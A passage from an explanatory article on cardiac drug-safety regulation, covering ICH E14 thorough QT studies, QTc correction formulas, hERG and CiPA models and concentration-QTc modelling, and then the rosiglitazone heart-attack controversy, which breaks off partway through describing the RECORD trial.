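E14 calls for a control with an effect of about 5 ms, close to the smallest change the study needs to detect. Moxifloxacin's effect is often larger. *Cardiac safety of indacaterol in healthy subjects*, a study of an inhaled lung drug, found that moxifloxacin lengthened QTc by 10.8 ms after an hour. Detecting an effect that large is only weak evidence that a study could detect one of about 5 ms.

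To address this problem, the ICH's *E14 Q&As (R1)* (2012) lets researchers either show that the lower confidence limit of the control's effect is above 5 ms or use a control whose effect is close to 5 ms. If the control's peak effect is very large, they can also look at times when it is smaller. In the indacaterol study, moxifloxacin's effect was 1.8 ms after 10 minutes, 3.7 ms after 20 and 8.3 ms after 40. This steady rise is good evidence that the researchers could detect small changes.

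### Measuring a change of 5 milliseconds

QTc varies by much more than 5 ms during the day with posture, activity, meals and the body's daily rhythm. *Dose-response relation between terfenadine (Seldane) and the QTc interval* (1996) reports on 28 healthy volunteers and 28 patients with stable heart disease, who each had 40 ECGs while taking a placebo. On average, a person's QTc fluctuated by 56 ms. Only one healthy volunteer had an average baseline QTc as high as 440 ms, but 14 of the 28 reached that level on at least one placebo recording.

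A single ECG before treatment and another afterwards would reveal almost nothing about a small drug effect, so researchers take several ECGs at each time point and average them. Under E14, a few skilled readers at a central laboratory usually measure the recordings without knowing the volunteer's identity, the treatment or the time of the recording. One reader measures all of a volunteer's recordings so that differences between readers are not mistaken for differences between treatments.

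The researchers then subtract twice. Suppose a volunteer's QTc is 400 ms before the drug and 411 ms two hours after it, a rise of 11 ms. On the placebo day, it goes from 402 to 406 ms over the same two hours, a rise of 4 ms. The estimated drug effect in this person at two hours is 11 − 4, or 7 ms. The researchers average these differences across all the volunteers to get the time-matched mean effect at two hours, and do the same for every other time point.

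Subtracting the placebo result removes the effect of lunch or the time of day. It also removes a statistical artefact that arises because the study excludes people whose QTc is high at the start. Some people qualify because their reading happened to be low that day, and their later readings will tend to rise even if the drug does nothing, but readings on the placebo will tend to rise too.

### Correcting for heart rate

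Researchers also need to separate a drug's effect on electrical recovery from its effect on heart rate. The two most common correction formulas use RR, the time between beats in seconds:

Bazett: QTc = QT/√RR

Fridericia: QTc = QT/∛RR

Bazett's square-root formula converts a QT interval of 360 ms at 75 beats per minute into a QTc of about 402 ms. Fridericia's cube-root formula gives 360/∛0.8, or about 388 ms. The 14 ms difference on the same heartbeat is larger than the effect the study is designed to detect.

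This would not matter if the drug did not change heart rate, because the same error would appear on the placebo day and cancel out. But suppose that Fridericia's formula is exactly right for a volunteer whose QT interval is 388 ms at 60 beats per minute, and that a drug raises her heart rate to 75 and does nothing else. Her QT interval falls to 360 ms. Fridericia's formula gives 388 ms both times, whereas Bazett's gives 388 and then 402 ms, an apparent lengthening of 14 ms. Even a rise of 5 beats per minute would produce an error of about 5 ms. If a drug instead slowed her heart from 60 to 50 beats per minute, Bazett's formula could hide about 12 ms of real lengthening.

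Bazett's and Fridericia's formulas both date from 1920, and Bazett based his on measurements in only 12 people (Lester, Paglialunga and Johnson, 2019, *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*). Doctors were still using Bazett's widely in 2005, so the ICH asked companies to submit results from both formulas, along with the uncorrected data. The FDA has since made Fridericia's the standard and no longer routinely expects Bazett's.

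Researchers can also fit a separate formula to each volunteer. They record many heartbeats at different heart rates before treatment and find the exponent that best removes the relationship between the QT interval and heart rate. In *The effects of apremilast on the QTc interval in healthy male volunteers*, the median exponent was 0.26, compared with 0.33 in Fridericia's formula and 0.5 in Bazett's. Individual correction needs a lot of data. Lester and colleagues cite one recommendation of 35 to 50 ECGs per person and another of at least 400 pairs of QT and RR measurements.

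An individual correction can also produce a misleading pass. Garnett (2012) describes a study in which one put the upper confidence limit below 10 ms at every time point. With Fridericia's formula, which fitted the volunteers' data better, the limit exceeded 10 ms at five time points, all when the drug's concentration was high.

### The decision rule

A thorough QT study is negative if the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the largest time-matched mean effect on QTc is below 10 ms. Otherwise it is positive. The upper bound is approximately:

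upper bound = mean effect + 1.645 × standard error

The standard error measures how far the average is likely to be from the true value by chance, and it shrinks as the number of volunteers grows. Published studies often give a two-sided 90% interval instead, which has the same upper end.

If the largest mean effect is 3 ms with a standard error of 1.5 ms, the upper bound is 3 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 5.5 ms, and the study is negative. If the largest mean effect is 7 ms with a standard error of 2 ms, the upper bound is 7 + 1.645 × 2, or about 10.3 ms, and the study is positive, even though the best estimate is well below 10 ms.

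The ICH chose this rule to give "reasonable assurance" that the true mean effect is no more than about 5 ms. The limit is set higher, at 10 ms, to allow for chance. For example, a study with a standard error of 1.5 ms and, for simplicity, one time point is negative if the measured effect is below about 7.5 ms. A drug with a true effect of 5 ms would pass about 95% of the time, and a drug with a true effect of 10 ms only 5% of the time.

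The result is less certain for drugs with effects in between. A drug with a true effect of 7 ms would pass about 64% of the time, or about 91% if the company enrolled enough volunteers to bring the standard error down to 1 ms. A negative study is therefore strong evidence against an effect of 10 ms but much weaker evidence against one of 6 or 7 ms.

A study that tested a high dose of terfenadine, or added an enzyme inhibitor, would have caught the drug's effect, but a study of the normal dose alone might well have been negative. At the normal dose of 60 mg twice a day, terfenadine lengthened QTc by an average of 6 ms in the 28 healthy volunteers of the 1996 study. With a standard error of 1.5 ms, the upper confidence bound would be about 8.5 ms, although the effect at its worst hour could have been greater than 6 ms. Any reasonable study would have detected the rise of about 80 ms in Honig's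 volunteers.

### Picking the largest of many time points

A drug's effect on QTc does not always peak when its blood level does, so researchers measure it repeatedly. *Midostaurin does not prolong cardiac repolarization defined in a thorough electrocardiogram trial*, a study of a cancer drug, measured it at nine time points, from just before the dose to 24 hours after. The drug could pass only if the upper bound was below 10 ms at all nine.

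This makes the rule stricter than it looks. Each mean effect includes some chance error, and the largest is likely to be one that chance pushed upwards. If a drug has no effect and the study has ten time points, the largest mean will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 3 ms, this is nearly 5 ms of apparent lengthening.

The table gives the chance of a positive result with ten time points, assuming that the difference between drug and placebo varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 ms and that errors at different time points are independent.

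| Volunteers | Standard error | Chance of a positive study if the drug has no effect | Chance if the true effect is always 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1.5 ms | Below 0.1% | 1% |
| 25 | 2 ms | 0.4% | 28% |
| 11 | 3 ms | 37% | 94% |

Errors a few hours apart in the same people tend to go in the same direction, so the true chance of a false positive is somewhat lower. Even so, with only 11 volunteers, a harmless drug would fail more than a third of the time, compared with about 5% if the researchers looked at a single time point.

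The bias makes a small study more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real effect, and gives companies a strong reason to run larger studies. *The Power of Phase I Studies to Detect Clinical Relevant QTc Prolongation* notes that the need for relatively large samples led people to question whether the studies were worth the cost. Concentration-QTc modelling, which regulators later accepted as an alternative, avoids the problem by estimating one relationship from all the measurements.

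Researchers only need to detect the effect of moxifloxacin, the positive control, at one time point, so testing several makes a chance finding more likely. The momelotinib and apremilast studies reduced this risk by using a stricter 98% interval for the comparison.

### Where the 5 ms figure came from

The ICH based the figure on experience with earlier drugs, because those that lengthened the mean QTc by about 5 ms or less did not appear to cause torsade. The reasoning goes back at least to *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2002), the concept paper that preceded E14. That paper refers to a drug's maximum effect, at high doses and with its breakdown fully blocked. Both documents sort drugs by the size of the effect, but E14 (2005) is more cautious about the middle of the range.

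| Mean increase in QTc | Concept paper, 2002 | ICH, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 5 ms | No association with torsade so far | Does not appear to cause torsade |
| 5 to 10 ms | No clear association with risk | Inconclusive, but some drugs associated with arrhythmia |
| 10 to 20 ms | Of concern, though regulators had approved some drugs with important uses | Inconclusive, but some drugs associated with arrhythmia |
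| Above 20 ms | Substantially more likely to cause arrhythmia | Substantially more likely to cause arrhythmia |

Neither document names the drugs behind the 5 ms figure or says whether the drafters chose it because it is just below terfenadine's 6 ms. Terfenadine would be weak evidence for that threshold, because many of the known cases occurred when blood levels of the drug were abnormally high and its effect on QTc was probably much larger.

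The ICH also acknowledges that nobody knows whether drugs that prolong the QT interval by less than 5 ms are safe or carry a risk too small to detect. The threshold is a practical judgement about when a drug needs closer attention, and the evidence does not show that risk begins at 5 ms.

### What a positive result leads to

The ICH calls QT prolongation an "imperfect biomarker" for the risk of arrhythmia and states that a positive study does not imply that the drug causes arrhythmia. It is also unclear whether the risk depends more on the corrected or the uncorrected QT interval.

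After a negative study, companies usually need only the ECGs that are routine for their type of drug. After a positive one, they record more ECGs in later trials, timed for when the drug's effect should peak. They pay close attention to women, older patients, children, and people with heart failure, low potassium or difficulty clearing the drug. Because torsade rarely occurs in a trial, they also compare how often patients on the drug and in the comparison group faint, have seizures or die suddenly. For the same reason, the ICH warns that a lack of torsade cases is not enough to dismiss a suspected risk.

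A drug that caused extreme prolongation in a few people but left most unaffected could have a small mean effect, so companies also count how many people have a QTc above 450, 480 or 500 ms, or a rise of more than 30 or 60 ms. The concept paper described the possibility of such drugs as troubling, though it was not known whether any existed.

A drug with a positive result can still reach the market. Regulators weigh the size of the effect against the drug's benefits and the available alternatives. They might accept a 15 ms effect in a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment, but not in a hay fever tablet when others are available. The ICH says a warning on the label may not be enough if doctors are unlikely to follow it. By 2005, regulators had seen doctors fail to follow the warnings on cisapride.

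## What QT testing has achieved and cost since 2005

No drug has left the US market because of a risk of torsade de pointes since the FDA implemented the ICH's QT guidelines in 2005, according to *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025). Ji, Johannesen and Garnett all work in the FDA division that reviews heart drugs. Their claim is the main evidence that the guidelines succeeded.

Ji and colleagues cite a 2013 paper for the claim, so the published support covers only the first eight years, although reviewers in their position would probably know about a later withdrawal. The FDA's *Finding a Better Test for Predicting the Risk Drugs Pose* makes the narrower claim that no *new* drug has been removed for arrhythmia risk. Some older drugs were withdrawn or restricted. The painkiller propoxyphene, on sale since 1957, left the US market in 2010 after a study showed that it disturbed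 the heart's electrical activity, with effects that included a longer QT interval. The anti-nausea drug ondansetron stayed on sale, but its 32 mg intravenous dose was off the market by the end of 2012. *Antiemetic-associated QT prolongation* cites this case as an example of how QT studies and reports from patients change a drug's label.

### Would the withdrawals have stopped anyway?

Terfenadine, grepafloxacin and cisapride all left the US market between 1990 and 2005. At that rate, about four more drugs would have followed in the next 20 years, with about a 2% chance of none. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for why none did, but the guidelines were not the only change. By 2005, regulators and companies had spent a decade learning to take QT prolongation seriously, and many of the worst older drugs were already off the market.

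Withdrawals are also a crude measure of harm, because a drug approved despite a positive study can cause an occasional case of torsade and stay on sale. Of the 424 QT study reports the FDA reviewed between 2016 and August 2024, 70 involved drugs that lengthened QTc. The guidelines have made it much less likely that a drug's effect on the QT interval will come as a surprise, but this does not mean they have eliminated torsade.

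The thorough QT study's share of the credit is harder to judge. Companies can test many candidate molecules for hERG block in cells before picking one to develop, and Ji and colleagues say companies have become better at avoiding likely blockers. Today a company would probably learn from these cell tests, without a human study, that terfenadine is a potent blocker, and would develop fexofenadine instead.

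However, laboratory and animal tests miss many drugs that lengthen the QT interval. *Modelling of clinical TQT studies outcomes from preclinical cardiovascular safety pharmacology studies* (Champéroux, Fares and Leishman, 2025) cites an analysis of 150 drugs, 43 of which had a positive thorough QT study. For 28 of those 43, almost two-thirds, the earlier tests had shown neither hERG block nor QT prolongation at concentrations up to 30 times the relevant peak level in human blood. Without the human studies, regulators would have had no warning that these 28 drugs lengthened QTc.

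Those 28 drugs were not necessarily as dangerous as cisapride, because a positive result can reflect an average effect of only a few milliseconds, which may be harmless. The sample is also skewed. Companies had presumably dropped many strong hERG blockers before the thorough QT study, so the earlier tests had little left to find. The most likely explanation is that early screening removed most of the really dangerous molecules and the human study detected smaller or less typical effects, which were added to drug labels, though nobody knows how many deaths those labels prevented.

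Animal studies might miss fewer drugs if researchers analysed them differently. Champéroux and colleagues reanalysed 51 existing dog studies with a new method and found QT prolongation of at least 5 ms in 35 of them. Conventional methods had missed it in 13 of the 35, including a study of a low dose of moxifloxacin. But the new method takes 12 readings an hour from each of the four dogs in a typical study and treats the 48 readings as if they came from 48 volunteers. Readings taken minutes apart from the same dog tend to be similar, so the method probably overstates the precision of its results.

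### What the studies cost

By the time the FDA wrote its account, drug developers had spent more than $1 billion on about 450 thorough QT studies, or roughly $2.2 million each. Estimates for a single study range from $1 million to $4 million. A crossover study usually needs 40 to 50 volunteers, and one that gives each treatment to a separate group needs 100 to 200 or more.

The FDA received 80 reports of deaths from heart rhythm abnormalities in patients taking cisapride. If the $1 billion had kept one similar drug off the market, the cost would have been about $12.5 million per reported death, though the true number of deaths is unknown. That price looks high but not absurd, if the studies did keep such a drug off the market and early screening would not have done so more cheaply.

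The timing of thorough QT studies adds to their expense. Companies most often run them late in phase 2 or during phase 3, according to *Early drug development assessment of proarrhythmic risk and cardiovascular safety*, so a bad result can come after years of work on the drug. This gives companies a reason to abandon a molecule at the first sign of hERG block.

Abandoned molecules may well be the larger loss. *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, an account of the work of the FDA's applied research division, says that the 2005 methods lacked specificity, meaning they raised too many false alarms, and that companies dropped drugs "sometimes unnecessarily". It would be very hard to estimate how many, because when a company drops a molecule over a hERG test, nobody finds out whether it would have harmed patients or how many it would have helped.

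### Why hERG block does not always lead to torsade

The fraction of the hERG current that a drug blocks depends on its concentration and its potency. If *C* is the concentration of free drug, meaning drug that is not bound to proteins in the blood, and IC₅₀ is the concentration that blocks half the current, then in the simplest case:

fraction blocked = *C*/(*C* + IC₅₀)

*A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework* (Sips, Bisotti and colleagues, 2026) collects both numbers for several well-known drugs. The last column shows the formula's result for each drug.

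| Drug | IC₅₀ for hERG | Peak free concentration in patients | Current blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verapamil | 214 nM | 60 nM | 22% |
| Dofetilide | 7 nM | 1.2 nM | 15% |
| Cisapride | 18 nM | 1.25 nM | 6% |
| Terfenadine | 165 nM | 0.225 nM | 0.1% |

Terfenadine's figure is tiny because the body normally converts nearly all of the drug before it reaches the heart. Verapamil, which doctors use for high blood pressure and angina, blocks the most hERG current of the four drugs, but it has little effect on QTc and causes little torsade. Dofetilide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, is well known for causing torsade. Ranking the four by hERG block alone would therefore wrongly make verapamil the most dangerous.

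Verapamil differs because it also blocks calcium channels. It slows both incoming calcium and outgoing potassium, and the two effects on the cell's recovery time roughly cancel out. Blocking calcium channels should also directly reduce the risk of torsade, because the extra impulses that start it arise when those channels reopen.

The hERG test wrongly flags verapamil as a risk, but the drug would probably pass a thorough QT study. When Sips and colleagues modelled data from human volunteers, the upper confidence bound for verapamil's effect on the QT interval stayed below 10 ms, while dofetilide's exceeded 10 ms at concentrations patients normally reach.

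Ranolazine, an angina drug, is a harder case because the human study can raise a false alarm too. It blocks hERG, but it also blocks the late sodium current, a small inward leak of sodium that continues after the initial rush and helps to keep the cell positive. Champéroux and colleagues list ranolazine among drugs that do not lengthen the QT interval in people. Its US label warns that it does, but doctors have linked few cases of torsade to it. According to the FDA, a drug that acts on sodium and calcium channels as well as hERG may stabilise the heart's rhythm even while lengthening the QT interval. A thorough QT study measures only the overall delay, so it cannot distinguish this delay from an equally long one caused by hERG block alone. FDA researchers have looked for other features of the ECG trace that might separate the two.

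### Predicting arrhythmia from several channels

The FDA, other regulators and partners in industry and universities set up the Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) to deal with this problem. Researchers first measure how strongly a drug blocks several ion channels in the human heart, including those for potassium, calcium and sodium. They then enter the results into a computer model of a human heart muscle cell, as *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* describes. The model calculates how the cell's voltage changes over a heartbeat and whether the drug makes the cell's electrical recovery unstable. Researchers also check ECGs from early human trials for effects that the channel measurements missed.

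Sips and colleagues show that a model with several channels can distinguish between verapamil and dofetilide, which a simpler tool had both rated as high risk. The more detailed simulation, which included the calcium channel, predicted that verapamil would shorten a heart cell's recovery by about 90 ms at one concentration and that dofetilide would lengthen it by about 71 ms. The verapamil figure was uncertain by ±56 ms, so its direction is more informative than its size.

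Such models can also simulate patients who would be at risk in a real trial. Sips and colleagues describe a simulation of women with kidney disease taking the standard dose of dofetilide, in which 10 of the 300 virtual hearts developed abnormal recovery. None did at the lower dose that the label recommends for such patients.

These results are encouraging, but the drugs' effects were already well known, and several of the researchers work for the company whose software they were demonstrating. Predicting the risk of an unfamiliar molecule is much harder. An FDA advisory committee endorsed CiPA's plan for validating its model in 2017. Regulators have since set out principles for using such models as supporting evidence, but they still rely mainly on the QT interval.

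### From a separate study to early trials

By 2013 many people in industry and regulation wanted to replace the thorough QT study. Kleiman, Shah and Morganroth acknowledged in *Replacing the thorough QT study* (2013) that E14 had caused considerable dissatisfaction "from many stakeholders at all levels". Their subtitle, "reflections of a baby in the bath water", suggests they feared losing something valuable along with the study's faults.

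That fear was well founded. Laboratory and animal tests missed many drugs that lengthened QTc in people, and CiPA was unproven. A convincing negative result in people also protects a useful drug from suspicion. The regulators eventually stopped insisting on a separate QT study but continued to require QT measurements in people.

The replacement uses the phase 1 trials that a company has to run anyway, in which small groups of volunteers take increasing doses. Researchers add high-quality ECGs and take blood samples at the same times, including from volunteers on placebo. They then plot each change in QTc against the concentration of the drug in the blood and fit a straight line:

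effect on QTc = intercept + slope × concentration

The effect is the change in QTc from baseline after allowing for placebo. The standard concentration-QTc model also allows for differences between volunteers and changes over the day. The company then works out the highest concentration patients are likely to reach. The result is negative if the upper confidence bound on the predicted effect at that concentration is below 10 ms.

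Suppose the intercept is 0.5 ms and the slope is 0.02 ms for each nanogram of drug per millilitre of blood. If the highest expected concentration is 200 ng/mL, the estimated effect is 0.5 + 0.02 × 200, or 4.5 ms. With a standard error of 1.5 ms, the upper bound is 4.5 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 7 ms, and the drug passes. If the company later discovers an interaction that doubles the concentration to 400 ng/mL, it can calculate the new effect from the same line, provided the trial tested concentrations that high. The estimate becomes 8.5 ms and, with the same standard error, the upper bound is about 11 ms, so the drug no longer passes.

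The line uses measurements from every dose and time point, so a small trial can be enough. To check this, researchers tested five drugs known to lengthen QTc and one that does not, in a trial designed like an ordinary phase 1 study. Nine volunteers received each drug, and six took a placebo. The model detected the effect of all five drugs and ruled out an effect of 10 ms for the sixth, matching the earlier thorough QT studies.

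*E14 Q&As (R3)*, which the ICH approved in December 2015, accepted this kind of analysis as a primary basis for decisions. A company can also leave out the positive control if the trial reaches at least twice the highest concentration expected in patients, because any real effect should be about twice as large there and even a less sensitive trial should detect it.

### Combining human, animal and laboratory results

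Many drugs cause nausea or other side effects before volunteers can reach double the highest expected concentration. The ICH addressed this in a draft of August 2020, which *Update on ICH E14 S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* summarises, and in final questions and answers that took effect in 2022. These rules let a company make up for the lower exposure with a "double negative". A hERG test must show a wider safety margin than those of drugs known to cause torsade, and a sensitive animal study must show no QTc prolongation at concentrations covering the highest expected in patients.

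For nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in the Covid-19 treatment Paxlovid, the FDA accepted combined evidence from a small trial and preclinical tests in place of a thorough QT study. In the trial, ten healthy volunteers took a high dose and a placebo on separate occasions. A thorough QT study would probably have needed several times as many volunteers. The dose produced concentrations only 1.5 times the highest expected in patients, which was not enough to justify omitting the positive control. But even the strongest solution in the hERG test reduced the current by just 12%, and monkeys showed no QT prolongation at twice the highest concentration expected in people.

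Verapamil could not have used this route, because its hERG margin is too narrow. The double negative helps companies clear drugs that barely affect the hERG channel, but it does little for the drugs CiPA was meant to help, which block the channel but are safe for other reasons.

The rules are looser for cancer drugs and other drugs that do not suit the standard design. For these drugs, researchers can rule out only a large effect, of about 20 ms. In principle, a double negative could support a stronger conclusion, but by 2025 no company had successfully used one this way.

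### How much testing has changed

Of the 424 reports that Ji and colleagues analysed, 47% were thorough QT studies, 26% used early trials as a substitute and 27% used the looser approach, mostly for cancer drugs. The mix changed over time:

| Share of reports the FDA reviewed | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough QT studies | 75% | 41% |
| Early trials used as a substitute | 6% | 39% |

Most of the fall came in a single year, and thorough QT studies made up 47% of reports by 2017. Their share fell because the total number of reports rose while the number of thorough QT studies stayed roughly stable. The new methods therefore account for much of the growth in QT testing, but there is little sign that companies run fewer thorough QT studies than in 2016.

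Companies run some thorough QT studies by choice. In 72% of the 134 conducted since 2016, the company had not asked the FDA to accept a substitute. In the other 38, the company had asked, and the FDA refused 36 times, usually because the early trials had not reached high enough drug concentrations. Companies seldom run a thorough QT study after the FDA accepts a substitute, so this group leaves out most successful requests and does not show that the agency refuses most of them.

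The thorough QT studies that remain are smaller. Compared with studies using the original analysis, those that relied mainly on concentration-QTc modelling had a median size 35% lower for crossover designs, 67% lower for designs that gave each treatment to a separate group, and 42% lower for a hybrid of the two. Companies chose their own methods, so other differences between the drugs may explain part of the gap.

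The model does not suit every drug. Of the 70 reports on drugs that lengthened QTc, about a quarter did not use it, mainly because the effect lagged behind the concentration in the blood or did not rise steadily with it. In the thorough QT study of macimorelin, which doctors use to diagnose growth hormone deficiency, volunteers took one high dose, and their QTc rose some time after the drug level had peaked. A model that allowed for the delay would have predicted a smaller effect at lower doses. But an FDA reviewer checked an earlier trial with three doses and found that QTc followed the same course at all of them. With data from the high dose alone, the agency might have underestimated the risk to patients.

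### Harms outside the QT interval

Ji and colleagues also report that some scientists worry the intense focus on QTc may lead companies to choose inferior drugs, abandon promising lines of research or overlook other serious toxicities. They give no example of a toxicity that researchers missed for this reason.

Fares and Champéroux (2025) argue in *Cardiovascular safety pharmacology* that regulators' attention to arrhythmia has "somewhat overshadowed" other risks to the heart and blood vessels, particularly changes in blood pressure. Standard animal studies do measure blood pressure, but young, healthy animals are very good at keeping it steady. In one study, a fairly high dose of verapamil greatly widened the animals' blood vessels, but their hearts pumped more blood and their blood pressure stayed the same. Older people and those with diabetes or high blood pressure may not compensate as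 well.

Small rises in blood pressure matter when many people take a drug for years. In 2022 the FDA proposed that companies developing drugs for long-term use should rule out an average rise in systolic blood pressure of 3 mmHg. The risk model behind that figure predicts that, among people already at moderate or high risk, such a rise would cause 0.5 to 1 extra heart attack, stroke or similar event per 1,000 people over ten years, or 5 to 10 per 100,000 each year. Terfenadine's torsade risk was perhaps 1 in 100,000 patients, so an unnoticed rise in blood pressure could do more harm than the arrhythmia that led to E14.

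Whether QT testing is to blame for the neglect is less clear. Companies had to check blood pressure in animals before E14, and might have paid no more attention to it without the guideline. Fares and Champéroux also work for a company that runs animal safety studies, so they have an interest in broader testing. Still, a research team has limited time and money, and a test that has a published threshold and can delay approval plausibly takes up more than its share.

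Regulators and companies are now reconsidering the wider set of laboratory and animal tests. The ICH's S7A guideline, which covers effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system, has not changed in 25 years. *Revisiting ICH S7A after 25 years* (Valentin, 2026) describes a February 2026 workshop on how to modernise it. In *Workshop on the Revision of ICH S7A*, HESI Global, a non-profit organisation that helped to host talks on the subject in Brussels, reports unanimous support for a revision that would replace mandatory tests with a judgement based on all the evidence. Fares and Champéroux say that S7B is also under revision. Companies still assess human data against the 10 ms limit that the ICH set in 2005.

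## Rosiglitazone and the 2008 cardiovascular rule for diabetes drugs

Doctors came to suspect terfenadine and cisapride through reports of individual patients, because torsade de pointes is rare and striking. Such reports could not raise the same suspicion about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that researchers later suspected of causing heart attacks, because heart attacks are already common in people with diabetes. Only a comparison of large groups could show whether the drug caused more of them, and the trials used to approve it were too small.

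### Approval on blood sugar

The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood glucose and HbA1c. Lower HbA1c protects small blood vessels, according to evidence from both type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes no insulin, and type 2, in which it responds poorly to insulin. HbA1c also falls within months, so companies could finish most trials in three to six months instead of waiting years for complications to develop.

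Warnings that a treatment could lower glucose and still harm the heart went back to 1970, when the University Group Diabetes Program reported on patients who had taken the drug tolbutamide for five to eight years. Their rate of cardiovascular death was about two and a half times that of patients treated with diet alone. The investigators stopped using tolbutamide, although total deaths had not risen significantly. An FDA background document (2018) lists this trial among four signals that raised concern about diabetes treatments, along with those from muraglitazar, rosiglitazone and the ACCORD trial.

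Muraglitazar was an experimental drug that acted on the same receptor as rosiglitazone, a protein called PPAR-γ that switches genes on and off and makes tissues more sensitive to insulin. In 2005 Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleagues pooled five muraglitazar trials. Of 2,374 patients on the drug, 35 died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. The relative risk was 2.23 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 4.66). The FDA did not approve muraglitazar, and its manufacturer stopped developing it.

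ACCORD, published in 2008, tested how far doctors should lower glucose. Investigators aimed for an HbA1c of 6% or less in the intensive group and 7% to 7.9% in the standard group. In the intensive group 257 patients died, against 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46). Yet the intensive group had slightly fewer primary outcome events (heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths), 352 against 371. Because ACCORD compared glucose targets, it could not show whether any particular drug was harmful, but its results made it harder to assume that lower glucose is always better for patients.

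### The 2007 meta-analysis

By 2006 rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, was earning GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) about $3.3 billion a year. The following May, Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, combined the results of 42 trials. They had no special access to data and used FDA documents, two large published trials and summaries GSK had posted on its public trial registry. Of the 35 trials they took from the registry, 26 had never appeared in a journal.

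| Outcome | Rosiglitazone (15,560 patients) | Comparison (12,283 patients) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Cardiovascular death | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. When events are as rare as these, it nearly equals the ratio of the risks. The result for heart attack was statistically significant, and the result for cardiovascular death narrowly missed significance. For death from any cause, the odds ratio was 1.18, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.55.

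Despite these ratios, the raw percentage of patients who had heart attacks was slightly lower on rosiglitazone (0.55%) than in the comparison groups (0.59%). This is because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. Most of the short trials put more patients on rosiglitazone than on the alternative. ADOPT, one of the two large trials, had 1,456 patients on rosiglitazone and 2,895 on other drugs, and it ran for longer, so it added many heart attacks to the comparison total.

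To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that the short trials have 40 heart attacks among 10,000 patients taking the drug (0.4%) and 15 among 5,000 not taking it (0.3%). A long trial has 30 among 1,500 taking the drug (2%) and 45 among 3,000 not taking it (1.5%). The drug raises the risk by a third in both the short trials and the long one. But pooling all the patients gives a rate of 0.61% with the drug and 0.75% without it, so the drug appears protective.

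Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only with others in the same trial, using the Peto method. For each trial, it takes the number of heart attacks observed on the drug, *O*, and the number expected if the drug made no difference, *E*. In a trial with ten heart attacks and 60% of its patients on the drug, *E* is 6. The method then adds up the differences:

ln(odds ratio) = Σ(*O* − *E*) / Σ*V*

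*V* is the variance of *O*, a measure of how much *O* tends to differ from *E* by chance. The published confidence interval implies that Σ*V* was about 36. Since ln 1.43 is about 0.36, Σ(*O* − *E*) must have been about 13. The alarm over rosiglitazone was therefore based on roughly 13 more heart attacks than expected, 86 instead of 73. By the same rough calculation, if doctors had wrongly diagnosed three of the 86, the interval would have included 1.

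### Criticisms of the method

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged most of this. They warned that small changes in how doctors classified events could alter the odds ratios. Most of the trials had no central committee to check the diagnoses, and the definitions of a heart attack were not available. Without individual patient records, they could not tell when an event happened or whether one patient had both a heart attack and a cardiovascular death. They called for a proper evaluation using the data held by GSK and the FDA.

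Uneven drop-out was a more awkward problem. More patients in the comparison groups left because their blood sugar was too high. If investigators then stopped recording their heart attacks, rosiglitazone would look worse than it was, because patients taking it were observed for longer. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that the FDA saw in 2010. In 66% of them, the drop-out rate was higher in the comparison group than in the rosiglitazone group.

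The same data show that many trials could contribute little. Fifteen of the 54 had no major cardiovascular events, and 21 more had events in only one group. Statisticians disagree about how to handle such trials. Nissen and Wolski left out six that had no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. The Peto method needs no correction when only one group has events, but it works best when the groups are similar in size, and in many of these trials they were not.

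Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, cautioned that with so few events the result of a meta-analysis can vary substantially with the choice of method. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of rosiglitazone's drug class, reports that the increase in heart attacks lost statistical significance under several other corrections, which it considers arguably more appropriate. It also notes that the reanalyses' estimates were all in the direction of harm. Much of the public argument was about whether the confidence interval included 1, which depended on the method, although an interval starting at 0.98 would have been nearly as worrying as one starting at 1.03.

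Rosiglitazone's known effects also gave a plausible reason to expect cardiovascular harm. At the higher daily dose, it raised LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, by an average of 18.6%, as its label disclosed. It was also known to bring on heart failure in susceptible patients. The FDA had approved the drug based on HbA1c, which suggested a benefit, while LDL cholesterol suggested harm. Nissen and Wolski doubted that cholesterol alone could explain heart attacks in trials as short as 24 weeks.

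The paper led to congressional hearings and an FDA safety alert. In July 2007 FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a later review. The FDA added a boxed warning about reduced blood flow to the heart, and American doctors quickly cut back on prescribing the drug.

### The RECORD trial

A large, long-term trial of rosiglitazone's cardiovascular effects, called RECORD, was already under way. European regulators had asked for such a study in 2000, when they authorised the drug after first rejecting it, and GSK paid for it. Across 23 countries, the trial recruited 4,447 patients whose glucose was too high on metformin or a sulfonylurea (an older type of glucose-lowering drug) alone. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half took metformin and a sulfonylurea together. The main outcome was a first hospital admission or death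 from cardiovascular causes, and the investigators set a risk margin of 1.20.

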